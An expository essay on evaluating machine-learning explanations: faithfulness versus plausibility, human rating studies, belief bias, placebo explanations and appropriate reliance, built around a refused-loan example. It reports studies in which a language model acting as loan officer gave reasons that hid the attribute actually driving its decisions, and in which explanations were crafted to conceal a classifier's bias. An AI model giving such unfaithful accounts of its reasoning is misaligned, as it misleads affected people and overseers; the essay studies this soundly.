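# Evaluating machine explanations with people and with programs

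## What is judged, and who can judge it

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what models do in terms people can understand. Modern models compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers. So researchers build methods that produce something shorter, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered, a sentence giving a reason, or a label for one component of the network. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a person can understand.

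An explanation can meet that definition and still be wrong, and checking it is difficult. A test set for an image classifier comes with correct labels, but explanations rarely come with correct answers to compare them against, so *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) treats their evaluation as a separate problem. Without those answers, a person, a formula, or a second model has to judge the explanation. The explained model is the model that the explanation is about.

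### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. For a loan application, the numbers might be −0.6 for income, −0.1 for postcode and +0.2 for years in the job. For a photograph, they usually appear as a heat map over the image. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with a higher income you would have been accepted". *Position*, a critique of the whole field by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), describes counterfactuals as a rare kind of explanation with a precise objective, which is to find the smallest change that alters the prediction.

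Language models introduced the self-explanation, a model's written account of why it gave an answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, also counts as a self-explanation when someone reads it as an explanation.

Other explanations describe a part of a network's interior, either a single neuron or a pattern of activity, typically in a short phrase such as "mentions of Texas". A recent method, the natural language autoencoder, uses one copy of a model to turn an internal state into a few fragments of English and another copy to try to rebuild the state from those fragments. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) criticises this method. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) calls work on internals mechanistic interpretability and work on particular outputs local explainability.

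The most common kind of explanation varies by source. Feature importance was the most common type in the conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that Nauta and colleagues reviewed. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 31% were on concept-based explanations, which look for human-understandable concepts inside the network, 19% on mechanistic interpretability and 18% on feature attribution, with some overlap. But when they surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 70.6% reported feature attribution. An evaluator outside a research laboratory will probably still see feature attributions most often.

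### One refused loan and four qualities

Suppose a bank's loan model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation in her letter is "low income". Her income is low, and banks do refuse people for that reason.

The bank's letter is plausible, meaning that it convinces the person who reads it, but it is not faithful, meaning that it does not accurately reflect what produced the loan model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating the two qualities, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a court relies on a model's prediction of reoffending. Someone has to test the loan model to show that the letter is unfaithful, because rereading the letter cannot reveal how the model responds to different inputs. The model accepts the application when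 only the postcode is changed, but refuses it when the original postcode is restored and the income is doubled.

Simulatability is how well a judge who has the explanation can predict what the model will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two versions. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and must work out how the input would have to differ to change the output.

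An unfaithful explanation can still pass such tests. For example, the bank's model might use only the postcode to judge 100 applicants. Forty applicants live in the refused area, and 36 of them have low incomes. The other 60 live elsewhere, and 6 of them have low incomes. A reader who has learned "low income means refusal" predicts the model correctly for 36 of the refused applicants and 54 of the accepted ones, or 90 out of 100. If every applicant moved across the postcode boundary with the same income, the same reader would be right for only 10. The explanation led to good predictions only while income and postcode were correlated, so a simulatability score means little unless we know which inputs the tester chose.

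Usefulness is whether the explanation helps a particular person do a particular job. The letter doesn't help the applicant, who takes on extra hours, applies again and is refused again. It does more harm to a compliance officer looking for discrimination, because it draws attention away from the fault. A faithful letter ("with a different postcode you would have been accepted") would help the officer a lot, but would hardly help the applicant unless she can move house. Moshkovitz and colleagues use age and race to make the same point, that a counterfactual can match the model's behaviour perfectly and still require a change that nobody can make.

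An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the text. When the answer is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The case is contrived, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users, regardless of what the explanations contain.

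The terms vary between authors. Nauta and colleagues call faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence", two of their twelve properties. Yang and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity", and their "persuasibility" combines comprehension, satisfaction and usefulness, so it is a poor measure of any one of them.

### A real loan model

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found something very similar to the bank's letter in language models acting as loan officers. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of an application that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one, citing the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern. It approved the other, where the ratio was identical, and said that good credit outweighed the concern.

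One flipped pair is weak evidence, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison over 2,500 applications and counted the flips in each direction. The two counts should be roughly equal if religion made no difference, but the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. In the flipped cases, it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its answers. The average effect is small, and smaller than the single pair might suggest. The method also relies on a language model to propose which attributes to vary, so it will miss the influence of any attribute that model leaves out. To test the method, the researchers planted secret preferences in another model's instructions, and the method detected 34 of 40.

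### What each judge has to go on

In each of the loan cases, a judge can assess only what it has evidence about. Someone who sees only the explanation has evidence about how convincing it is, but not about what happened inside the explained model.

| Judge | What it works from | Result for the "low income" letter |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate | The explanation, often with the input and output | They find it convincing and give a high score |
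| People who perform a task | The explanation, plus a job whose results someone can check | Loan officers told to catch improper refusals let this one through, and their error count shows it |
| Formulas computed from the model | The explained model's outputs on altered inputs | Income has no effect and postcode reverses the decision, so the score is low |
| Second models that predict the explained model | Explanations, with the real outputs as the answer key | 90% correct on ordinary applicants, 10% on the moved ones |
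| Language models that rate | Usually the same text that a human rater reads | They may find it convincing as well |

A language model used as a rater (an LLM rater) has only the evidence a human reader would have, unless someone gives it the results of experiments. Its score can still look like a measurement of the explained model because the rating is automatic, like a formula's.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for a stricter rule, that human judgement should play no part in evaluating whether an explanation is faithful. Their reason is that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with "correct" explanations written by people, since those record what the model should have done. The rule seems right when people judge an explanation only by reading it. A reader who expects banks to look at income will mark down a letter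 that gives postcode as the reason, even if the model did use postcode. As Nauta and colleagues note, inspection cannot separate a bad explanation from a faithful report of a bad model. But the rule goes too far in excluding people altogether. A clerk who changes the postcode and runs the model again has exactly the evidence required. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, among the existing tests of faithfulness, and there the real output settles whether the person was right.

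Automatic checks can also lack evidence. Šekrst and Geld argue that a check has to be independent of the explanation it tests, and their example of a good one is a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal component labeled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that component and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the predicted change would not have appeared. In a natural language autoencoder, by contrast, one copy of the model describes an internal state in English, and the description passes if a second copy can rebuild the state from it. A description might pass this check without explaining what the state represents, just as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing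 its contents.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the most widely used classification of evaluations, which sorts them into three levels by how much they involve people.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on real tasks. Loan officers at the bank would handle actual applications with and without the explanations, and the evaluator would count errors or discriminatory refusals. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a further comparison, with explanations that people wrote for the same task.
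- Human-grounded evaluation puts people, often laypeople, on simplified tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or predict what the loan model will do with a made-up applicant. It costs less and reaches more participants.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A formula stands in for explanation quality, for example the number of rules in an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation, where a method is still immature, or where human experiments would be unethical.

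The levels describe an evaluation's realism and cost, and they do not correspond to the four qualities. Asking people to choose the better of two explanations measures plausibility, and asking them to predict the loan model's output measures simulatability, yet both tests are human-grounded. The measures at the lowest level are even more varied. The length of an explanation and the effect of deleting its top-ranked inputs are both computed with formulas, but only the second depends on the explained model's behaviour.

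Researchers also disagree about the role people should play in evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat a formula as a proxy whose use must be justified by experiments with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues go further and ask researchers to show that an automatic metric predicts how well people perform a specific task, because otherwise the metric may be precise but meaningless. Jacovi and Goldberg want people kept out of the measurement of faithfulness altogether. Much of the conflict disappears once evaluators specify which quality they are measuring. A survey of loan officers can't settle whether the postcode drove a refusal, because that is a fact about the loan model. But whether knowing this helps the officers depends on them, so a formula can only be a proxy for testing it with them.

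### How often researchers involve people

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and ended with 312 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence (a few examples that looked reasonable), 58% had some quantitative evaluation, and 22% had a user study. Of the papers with user studies, 23% involved domain experts, or about 16 of the 312. The share with user studies stayed near 20% throughout the period, while the share with quantitative evaluation grew slightly. Quantitative evaluations did not necessarily test faithfulness, since coherence, or how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe, was among the properties that authors measured most often.

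Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Of these, 253 had a phrase suggesting human evaluation in the title or abstract. The researchers read those and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included a test of the method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

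That number is best read as a lower bound. Suh and colleagues opened only the 253 papers that matched their phrases, so they missed any study that the abstract did not mention. The filter required a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The second list does not include "study", so an abstract that mentions only "a user study" would not match. Suh and colleagues fairly reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%, which is still low.

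The newest count falls in between. Of the 617 papers from 2023 and 2024 that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. A language model extracted these answers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 sampled questions, so the 11% is approximate. The 11% also does not establish a decline from 22%, because the two reviews cover different conferences and types of paper. A reasonable estimate seems to be that between one in ten and one in five papers at the large machine learning conferences include user studies. Neither review covers conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

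We also can't tell what people judged just from knowing that they took part in an evaluation. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with human validation, 13 did not report how many participants they had. In many, the evaluation consisted essentially of asking participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the output was explainable, or asking whether they preferred it to an alternative with obvious flaws.

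## Asking people to rate explanations

The simplest way to involve people in an evaluation is to show them explanations and ask how good they are. Their answers measure plausibility. A rater may find an explanation convincing because it is clear and relevant, or because of human prejudice, a systematic tendency to favour explanations for reasons other than their quality. Either cause can produce a rating of 8 out of 10, so the study has to be designed to separate the two.

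### Scales, pairs and marked passages

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) ran a fairly typical rating study. They recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $0.20 each to review 14 images. Each image came with a label, such as "dog", and a heat map of the areas that an image classifier had supposedly used. Participants rated from 1 to 10 "how good" the AI was at explaining the labeled object. The first four images were the same for everyone and served as practice and an attention check, so the researchers discarded those ratings.

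People use a ten-point scale differently, and one person may give an 8 where another would give a 6. Mohseni and colleagues therefore subtracted each participant's average from that participant's ratings. This is a problem when raters see different explanations, because the subtraction also removes a high average that was deserved, such as that of someone who happened to get the ten best heat maps.

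Paired comparisons avoid this problem. Participants choose between two explanations, so they have no scale to interpret, but the one they choose may still be poor. *Trust Me on This* (2026) used pairs of responses from a system that looks up documents and writes an answer from them. One response in each pair was objectively better. The study had two stages so that the researchers could measure how explanations changed people's judgements. Participants did not always trust the better response.

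In a third design, people mark what they consider important, and researchers compare explanations with the marks. Mohseni and colleagues had ten people outline the most representative areas of each image. They combined the outlines into a mask that weights each pixel by how many people selected it, then scored each heat map by its average difference from the mask. The mask can be reused, so testing a new explanation method doesn't require new raters. The mask scores correlated only moderately with the 1–10 ratings (r = 0.428), though better than scores from a plain outline of the animal (r = 0.268). People tend to mark the animal's face, but a plain outline gives the face no more weight than the tail.

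Mohseni and colleagues state that their benchmark does not measure faithfulness. If a classifier recognises dogs by their leads, a faithful heat map highlights the lead but gets a low score.

The ratings also showed some biases. No participant gave any heat map less than 3, although several maps scored very badly against both the mask and the outline. Participants rated the blocky maps from one method (LIME) lower than the smooth maps from another (Grad-CAM), which the mask scores did not justify. They were also harder on maps that missed part of the animal than on maps that highlighted background. This last bias seems the most worrying, because highlighted background would reveal a classifier that relies on the lead.

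### Measuring disagreement

Raw agreement between raters can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 explanations into good and bad. Each calls 80 of them good, and they give the same label to 80 of the 100. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is low. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups of raters and to numerical scales.

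High agreement doesn't make the ratings right. If every rater expects banks to look at income, they will all approve of the "low income" letter and kappa will be high, even if the model didn't use income.

It also helps to know whether scores vary because of the people or because of the items. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, borrowed a model from educational testing for this. They showed 796 people explanations of two models and asked which model was more accurate. They then estimated

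Pr(correct) = logit⁻¹(α + β + Xθ)

where α is the person's ability, β is the easiness of the item, Xθ collects the effects of the experimental conditions and the person's background, and logit⁻¹ turns the sum into a probability. The items varied more than the people did, and this variation was larger than almost every effect of the experimental conditions, including the explanation method. So a study with hundreds of raters and ten items may mostly be telling us about the ten items.

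### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017) argued in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that bias in ratings can distort a whole research field as well as individual scores. The paper is a short position paper without an experiment.

Herman treats an explanation as a simple model that approximates a complicated one. If explanations must follow a fixed format, such as decision trees at most ten questions deep, a descriptive explanation is the tree that matches the complicated model as closely as possible. A persuasive explanation matches it less closely in order to suit the reader's knowledge, preferences or patience. Persuasive explanations need not be dishonest, and the most common kind is ordinary simplification.

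Scoring explanations by human approval is a problem because people understand and trust models better when the models match their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, approval is no longer a good measure of faithfulness, and a method can score higher by agreeing with the user's mistake than by reporting what the model does. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani which suggests that the effect can be large. Participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it.

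Journals and conferences favour the methods that raters score highest, other researchers copy those methods, and new methods compete on the same scores. After a few rounds, the surviving methods may fit the raters' prejudices without anyone having intended this or knowing which features the raters approved of.

Most papers on explanation methods have no user study, so formal ratings can't be how most methods are selected. But many authors show only a few examples that look reasonable. Choosing methods this way also selects for plausibility, with the authors as the only raters.

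Herman proposes two remedies. One is to build the explanation in two steps, starting with the most faithful version (say, a tree 40 levels deep) and then altering it for the reader (by cutting it at level 10). A formula can check the first step, and people are needed only for the second. The other is to write the user's beliefs into the quantity that the method minimises, with a term such as

C × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

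where the sum runs over inputs and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. The term still pulls explanations towards the user's beliefs, but at least the pull is visible and someone can remove it. Herman admits that it requires a record of what users believe, which is expensive to collect and never complete. The two-step remedy looks much more practical.

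### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it is believable rather than logical. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats, though both are valid. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, point out that time pressure makes the bias worse, and online workers who are paid by the task have an incentive to hurry.

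González and colleagues tested whether belief bias could change which explanation method wins. Their explained models answered questions by selecting a few words from a Wikipedia passage. They used three models:

- HIGH was a good model, correct on about 75% of the study's questions.
- MEDIUM was a smaller model that scored about 20 points lower on a standard accuracy measure (F1).
- LOW ignored the meaning of the question. The researchers had trained it to select the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared, which was correct about 15% of the time.

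The study compared two methods of feature attribution. Gradients measure how much the output would change if each word's numerical representation changed slightly. Integrated gradients add up these measurements along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Each method highlighted the ten words it scored highest.

In one protocol, a prediction task, 123 participants selected the words they thought the model would choose, then saw its actual choice before the next question. Some passages contained an added distractor sentence of a kind that fools models but not people. The researchers treated each person's first 15 answers as training and excluded them. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the model's choices.

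| Explained model and passages | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH, ordinary | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| HIGH, with distractors | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| LOW, ordinary | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| LOW, with distractors | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

An evaluator who tested only HIGH on ordinary passages, as most earlier studies had done, would conclude that integrated gradients are better. With LOW, plain gradients are better by 9 to 11 points. Without explanations, participants held on to their prior beliefs. On ordinary passages with LOW, they gave the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer 16% of the time, even though they kept seeing the model's actual answers. With gradients, they gave the correct answer only 6% of the time, because they had worked out that the model would not give it.

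In the other protocol, 48 participants saw the highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better in practice. Between HIGH and LOW, they chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, a difference that was not significant. Between HIGH and MEDIUM, they chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients but 52% with integrated gradients, which is little better than chance. Participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant in half of the comments on integrated gradients and about 15% of the comments on gradients.

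The results show that changing which model is explained can reverse a ranking. I am less sure that belief bias explains the whole reversal, because LOW differs from HIGH in two ways in this design. It clashes with people's expectations, but it also follows a rule about a single word, and gradients may simply be good at exposing such rules.

González and colleagues also leave open whether integrated gradients were the more faithful method. If they were, words that online workers found irrelevant might have been useful to an engineer.

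### Explanations that carry no information

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a library photocopier. For a small job, 60% of people agreed to a bare request, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information to the request.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) repeated the idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." On all but one of the trust questions, the typical answer was higher with either kind of explanation than with none, and the placebo and real-explanation groups gave similar answers. Participants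 chose meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

This evidence is only suggestive, because each group had ten people, all from IT backgrounds, and the researchers ran no significance tests. In the salad result, people given the placebo explanation read that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That reason is empty, but the group without explanations apparently never saw the promise of the best result, which also weakens the comparison.

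Dinu and colleagues ran a much larger test with two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One was trained on New York data and the other on Los Angeles data, so the first was more accurate. Participants saw a bar chart of feature importances for each model and had to pick the more accurate model. For some participants, the importances were random numbers.

| Source of the importances | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data | Correct, overall |
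|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Ridge and lasso are simple models that people often consider self-explanatory, and SHAP is a popular method of feature attribution. On the sparse data, which had eight extra features, people shown SHAP scored 19.5 points above guessing, but those shown random numbers as a placebo scored 10 points above it. This was probably because the display also showed each model's error on an example. Choosing the model with the lower error gave the right answer on 5 of the 10 dense items and 6 of the 10 sparse ones, very close to the placebo group's scores. Without the placebo, this leak would have been easy to miss. Compared with the placebo, SHAP's advantage was about 9 points, and ridge regression did worse than random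 numbers.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared people's opinions of explanations with what they learned from them. Online workers were taught chess tactics, and the program recommended a move whenever they made a practice mistake. Some participants also got a placebo ("This move is the most advantageous") and others got an explanation they could act on ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). Participants were about equally satisfied with both, and did not see more explanatory power in the explanation they could act on, but those who received it scored better on later puzzles. The researchers had also predicted that placebos would satisfy people more than no explanation, but found no significant difference.

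Other experiments provide stronger evidence against the placebo effect. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any condition, and they lowered it for the most accurate of three classifiers. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer participants followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019) that participants underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

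These results probably conflict partly because the studies used different kinds of placebo. An empty sentence gives readers nothing to object to, whereas randomly highlighted words look like a malfunction. That would not explain the Eurovision result, where people mostly relied on their own intuitions. The placebo effect can occur but doesn't always, so it seems safest for each study to measure it.

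### Preferences that did not predict performance

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people prefer the explanations that help them most. Participants saw photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, correct 75% of the time, recommended an answer. It gave either inductive explanations (four photographs of meals it classed as similar) or deductive ones (a list of the main ingredients it had recognised). Each participant saw both kinds.

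Of the 65 participants who received explanations, 65% trusted the AI with deductive explanations more, 68% found it more helpful and 63% preferred it overall. The type of explanation made little difference to participants' accuracy when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the deductive explanations most of them preferred, compared with 63% with inductive ones.

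The preference also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 participants predicted the AI's decision instead of making the decision themselves. In this task, 62% preferred the inductive explanations, and performance was the same with both types of explanation. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suspect that mental effort is responsible. A prediction task forces people to study the explanation, so they like the easier kind. People making their own decisions can skip the explanation, and a list of ingredients may look competent without anyone checking it. This account fits an in-person study in which 11 participants made their own decisions but had to think aloud. Eight preferred the inductive explanations, as people had in the prediction task. Asking raters to comment as they go may therefore change the preferences they report.

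### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these experiments came from researchers or from formulas. A language model can write a fluent case for almost any answer, which should make ratings easier to sway. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human plausibility ratings for 200 answers to commonsense questions. Reading a language model's argument for or against an answer shifted people's ratings. People can usually judge commonsense questions without help, so prior beliefs evidently offer limited protection against a good argument.

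Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates whether answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and each condition had 25 participants. Participants accepted 57.3% of the answers when they saw only the answer, and 66.0% when a language model also argued for it. The researchers conclude that such arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their results support this only weakly. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 75%, and the totals imply that acceptance of wrong ones rose from about 54% to 57%, a small change for a study of this size. The group that saw only the answer also had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted (47.3%), which does not fit the claim that explanations increase false trust.

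Their comparison of participants' opinions with their performance is more useful here. Participants who saw the model's full reasoning, the text it generated before answering, judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, which tied for the best result. Yet participants rated full reasoning and summaries of it as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. Understanding how a model reached an answer is not quite the same as judging the answer correctly, but an evaluator who relied on the helpfulness ratings would have dropped one of the two best conditions.

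The condition that tied with it gave arguments for and against the answer. Arguing for only one side did less well in another experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), where explanations made people rely on the AI more without making their decisions more accurate.

### Remedies

A placebo group separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation. The evaluator still needs a group with no explanation, since the placebo effect is the difference between that group and the placebo group. The placebo should resemble a real explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations written for a different case, which keeps the length, vocabulary and tone and removes only the relevance. Its judges were language models standing in for readers, so the results are weak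 evidence about people, but the control would work equally well in a human study.

A deliberately wrong explanation tests whether raters can tell true explanations from false ones. It is a known-answer case, meaning a test case whose fault the evaluator knows in advance. For example, the evaluator could mix the bank's "low income" letter with faithful letters of the same style. If raters score it as highly as the others, their ratings provide no information about faithfulness. People who see only the letters will probably fail this test. The evaluator should tell participants afterwards which explanations were false.

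Hiding the names of the methods stops raters from favouring a famous method or the researchers' own. Raters may also recognise a method by the look of its output, as the blocky and smooth heat maps showed. Dinu and colleagues drew every method's output as the same style of bar chart so that participants could not tell the methods apart. This is the right choice for comparing content, but a study meant to choose between finished products should keep each one's appearance, because users will see it.

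Models that violate expectations control for belief bias, since raters can't do well by assuming that the model will answer as they would. González and colleagues also suggest invented settings in which nobody has prior beliefs, and mention a study in which participants considered recipes and medicines for aliens. Invented settings remove useful knowledge as well as prejudice, so they suit general questions about explanation methods better than tests of a medical product. González and colleagues also recommend clear instructions and no time pressure, because people fall back on their beliefs when a task is vague or rushed.

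Raters recruited from the intended audience have the right knowledge, but their prior beliefs can bias them more. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), 22 students and 22 doctors judged models whose explanations were either faithful or unfaithful, and either agreed or disagreed with medical knowledge. The students trusted models more when the explanations were faithful, while the doctors trusted them more when the explanations agreed with what they knew. The samples are small, but experts have more beliefs for an explanation to contradict, so an evaluator who replaces online workers with specialists should expect more belief bias.

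### Are the users' prejudices data?

A reasonable objection to all these controls is that an explanation has to work for its intended users, prejudices included. If doctors reject every explanation that contradicts their training, the hospital needs to know this before it buys the system, and it can't learn this from an experiment about aliens.

The objection is correct when the goal is to predict whether users will accept an explanation. The raw ratings of intended users are then the right measure, and removing the effect of their prejudices would make the prediction worse. But users may accept an explanation that doesn't work. The participants in the meal experiment were the users of that system, and most of them preferred the explanations with which they caught fewer errors. If an explanation has to work for its users, the evaluator should give them the task and count their mistakes.

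Users' prejudices are also more informative when the study measures them separately. Suppose loan officers rate faithful and unfaithful letters, some of each giving a reason the officers expect and some giving one they don't. If letters with an expected reason average 8 and letters with an unexpected reason average 5, whether or not they are faithful, then an expected reason raises the rating by three points and faithfulness has no effect. The bank then knows that officers will doubt a letter that names the postcode, and can add a demonstration in which changing the postcode reverses the decision. This is Herman's two-step remedy, in which the content is fixed first and users' beliefs then shape its presentation.

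Using the same ratings to choose between the letters would be a mistake, because the officers would choose the unfaithful "low income" letter.

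## Testing whether an explanation earns deserved trust

An explanation can raise people's trust in a bad model as easily as in a good one. To find out whether the trust is deserved, an evaluator has to watch people make decisions with the model's help, in cases where the right answers are known.

### Three measurements called trust

Stated trust is how much people say they trust the model, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Reliance is how often they follow the model. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

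Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, object that many studies equate stated trust with reliance. An officer short of time may follow a model she distrusts, and an officer confident in his own judgment may override a model he trusts. Neither stated trust nor reliance depends on whether the model was right, so measuring them can't show that the trust was deserved.

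### Why build trust, and why not maximise it

The main argument for building trust is that people don't use a system they distrust. Suppose loan officers working alone decide 70 of 100 applications correctly, and a model decides 80 correctly. If the officers ignore the model, they make ten more errors than it would have, and those errors harm applicants.

People affected by a decision also have a claim to judge the reasons for it. The refused applicant can correct a wrong figure or file a complaint only if she knows what the decision depended on. This is an argument for giving her reasons she can test, even though they may well lower her trust in the bank. She would be right to trust it less if the letter gave her postcode as a reason.

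An evaluator who maximised trust would count that honest letter as a failure. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) mention a medical model that had learned to treat a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its explanations served their purpose by helping medical experts notice this and become suspicious of the model.

Trust can also rise when it shouldn't. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier that predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, the two factors that 47 law students most wanted left out, and ignored the two they most wanted included, earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They then generated three explanations, each a set of if-then rules that matched the classifier's predictions in at least 97% of cases. Each of 41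 students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
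| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, and 9.1% is probably one student out of eleven. The ratio between 88% and 9.1% is therefore unreliable, but the direction of the effect is much less doubtful.

The misleading explanations could match the classifier closely because other inputs were correlated with race and gender, as income was with postcode in the loan example. If the correlation were perfect, the explanations would match the classifier perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six more students explore several explanations of the classifier, including ones that separated defendants by race or gender. Only one of the six would have trusted the classifier.

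### One hundred decisions

The law students reported an attitude but did not decide any cases. Suppose instead that officers decide 100 yes-or-no cases with help from a model that is right in 80 of them. One group sees only the model's answers, and another also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, officers follow | 70 | 76 |
| Model right, officers override | 10 | 4 |
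| Model wrong, officers follow | 12 | 18 |
| Model wrong, officers override | 8 | 2 |
| Agreement with the model | 82% | 94% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 78% | 78% |

With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one. Accuracy is 70 + 8 = 78 without explanations and 76 + 2 = 78 with them. With explanations, the officers follow six more right answers and six more wrong ones, which raises agreement by 12 points but leaves accuracy unchanged.

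Over-reliance, the share of the model's wrong answers that people follow, rises from 12 out of 20 (60%) to 18 out of 20 (90%). Under-reliance, the share of the model's right answers that people override, falls from 10 out of 80 (12.5%) to 4 out of 80 (5%). Someone who saw only the change in under-reliance would think the explanations were a success.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the people harmed change. If the model's 20 errors are all wrongful refusals of people from one postcode, 18 of those people are now refused loans instead of 12. The officers' own mistakes harm fewer other applicants, so more of the harm falls on people from that postcode.

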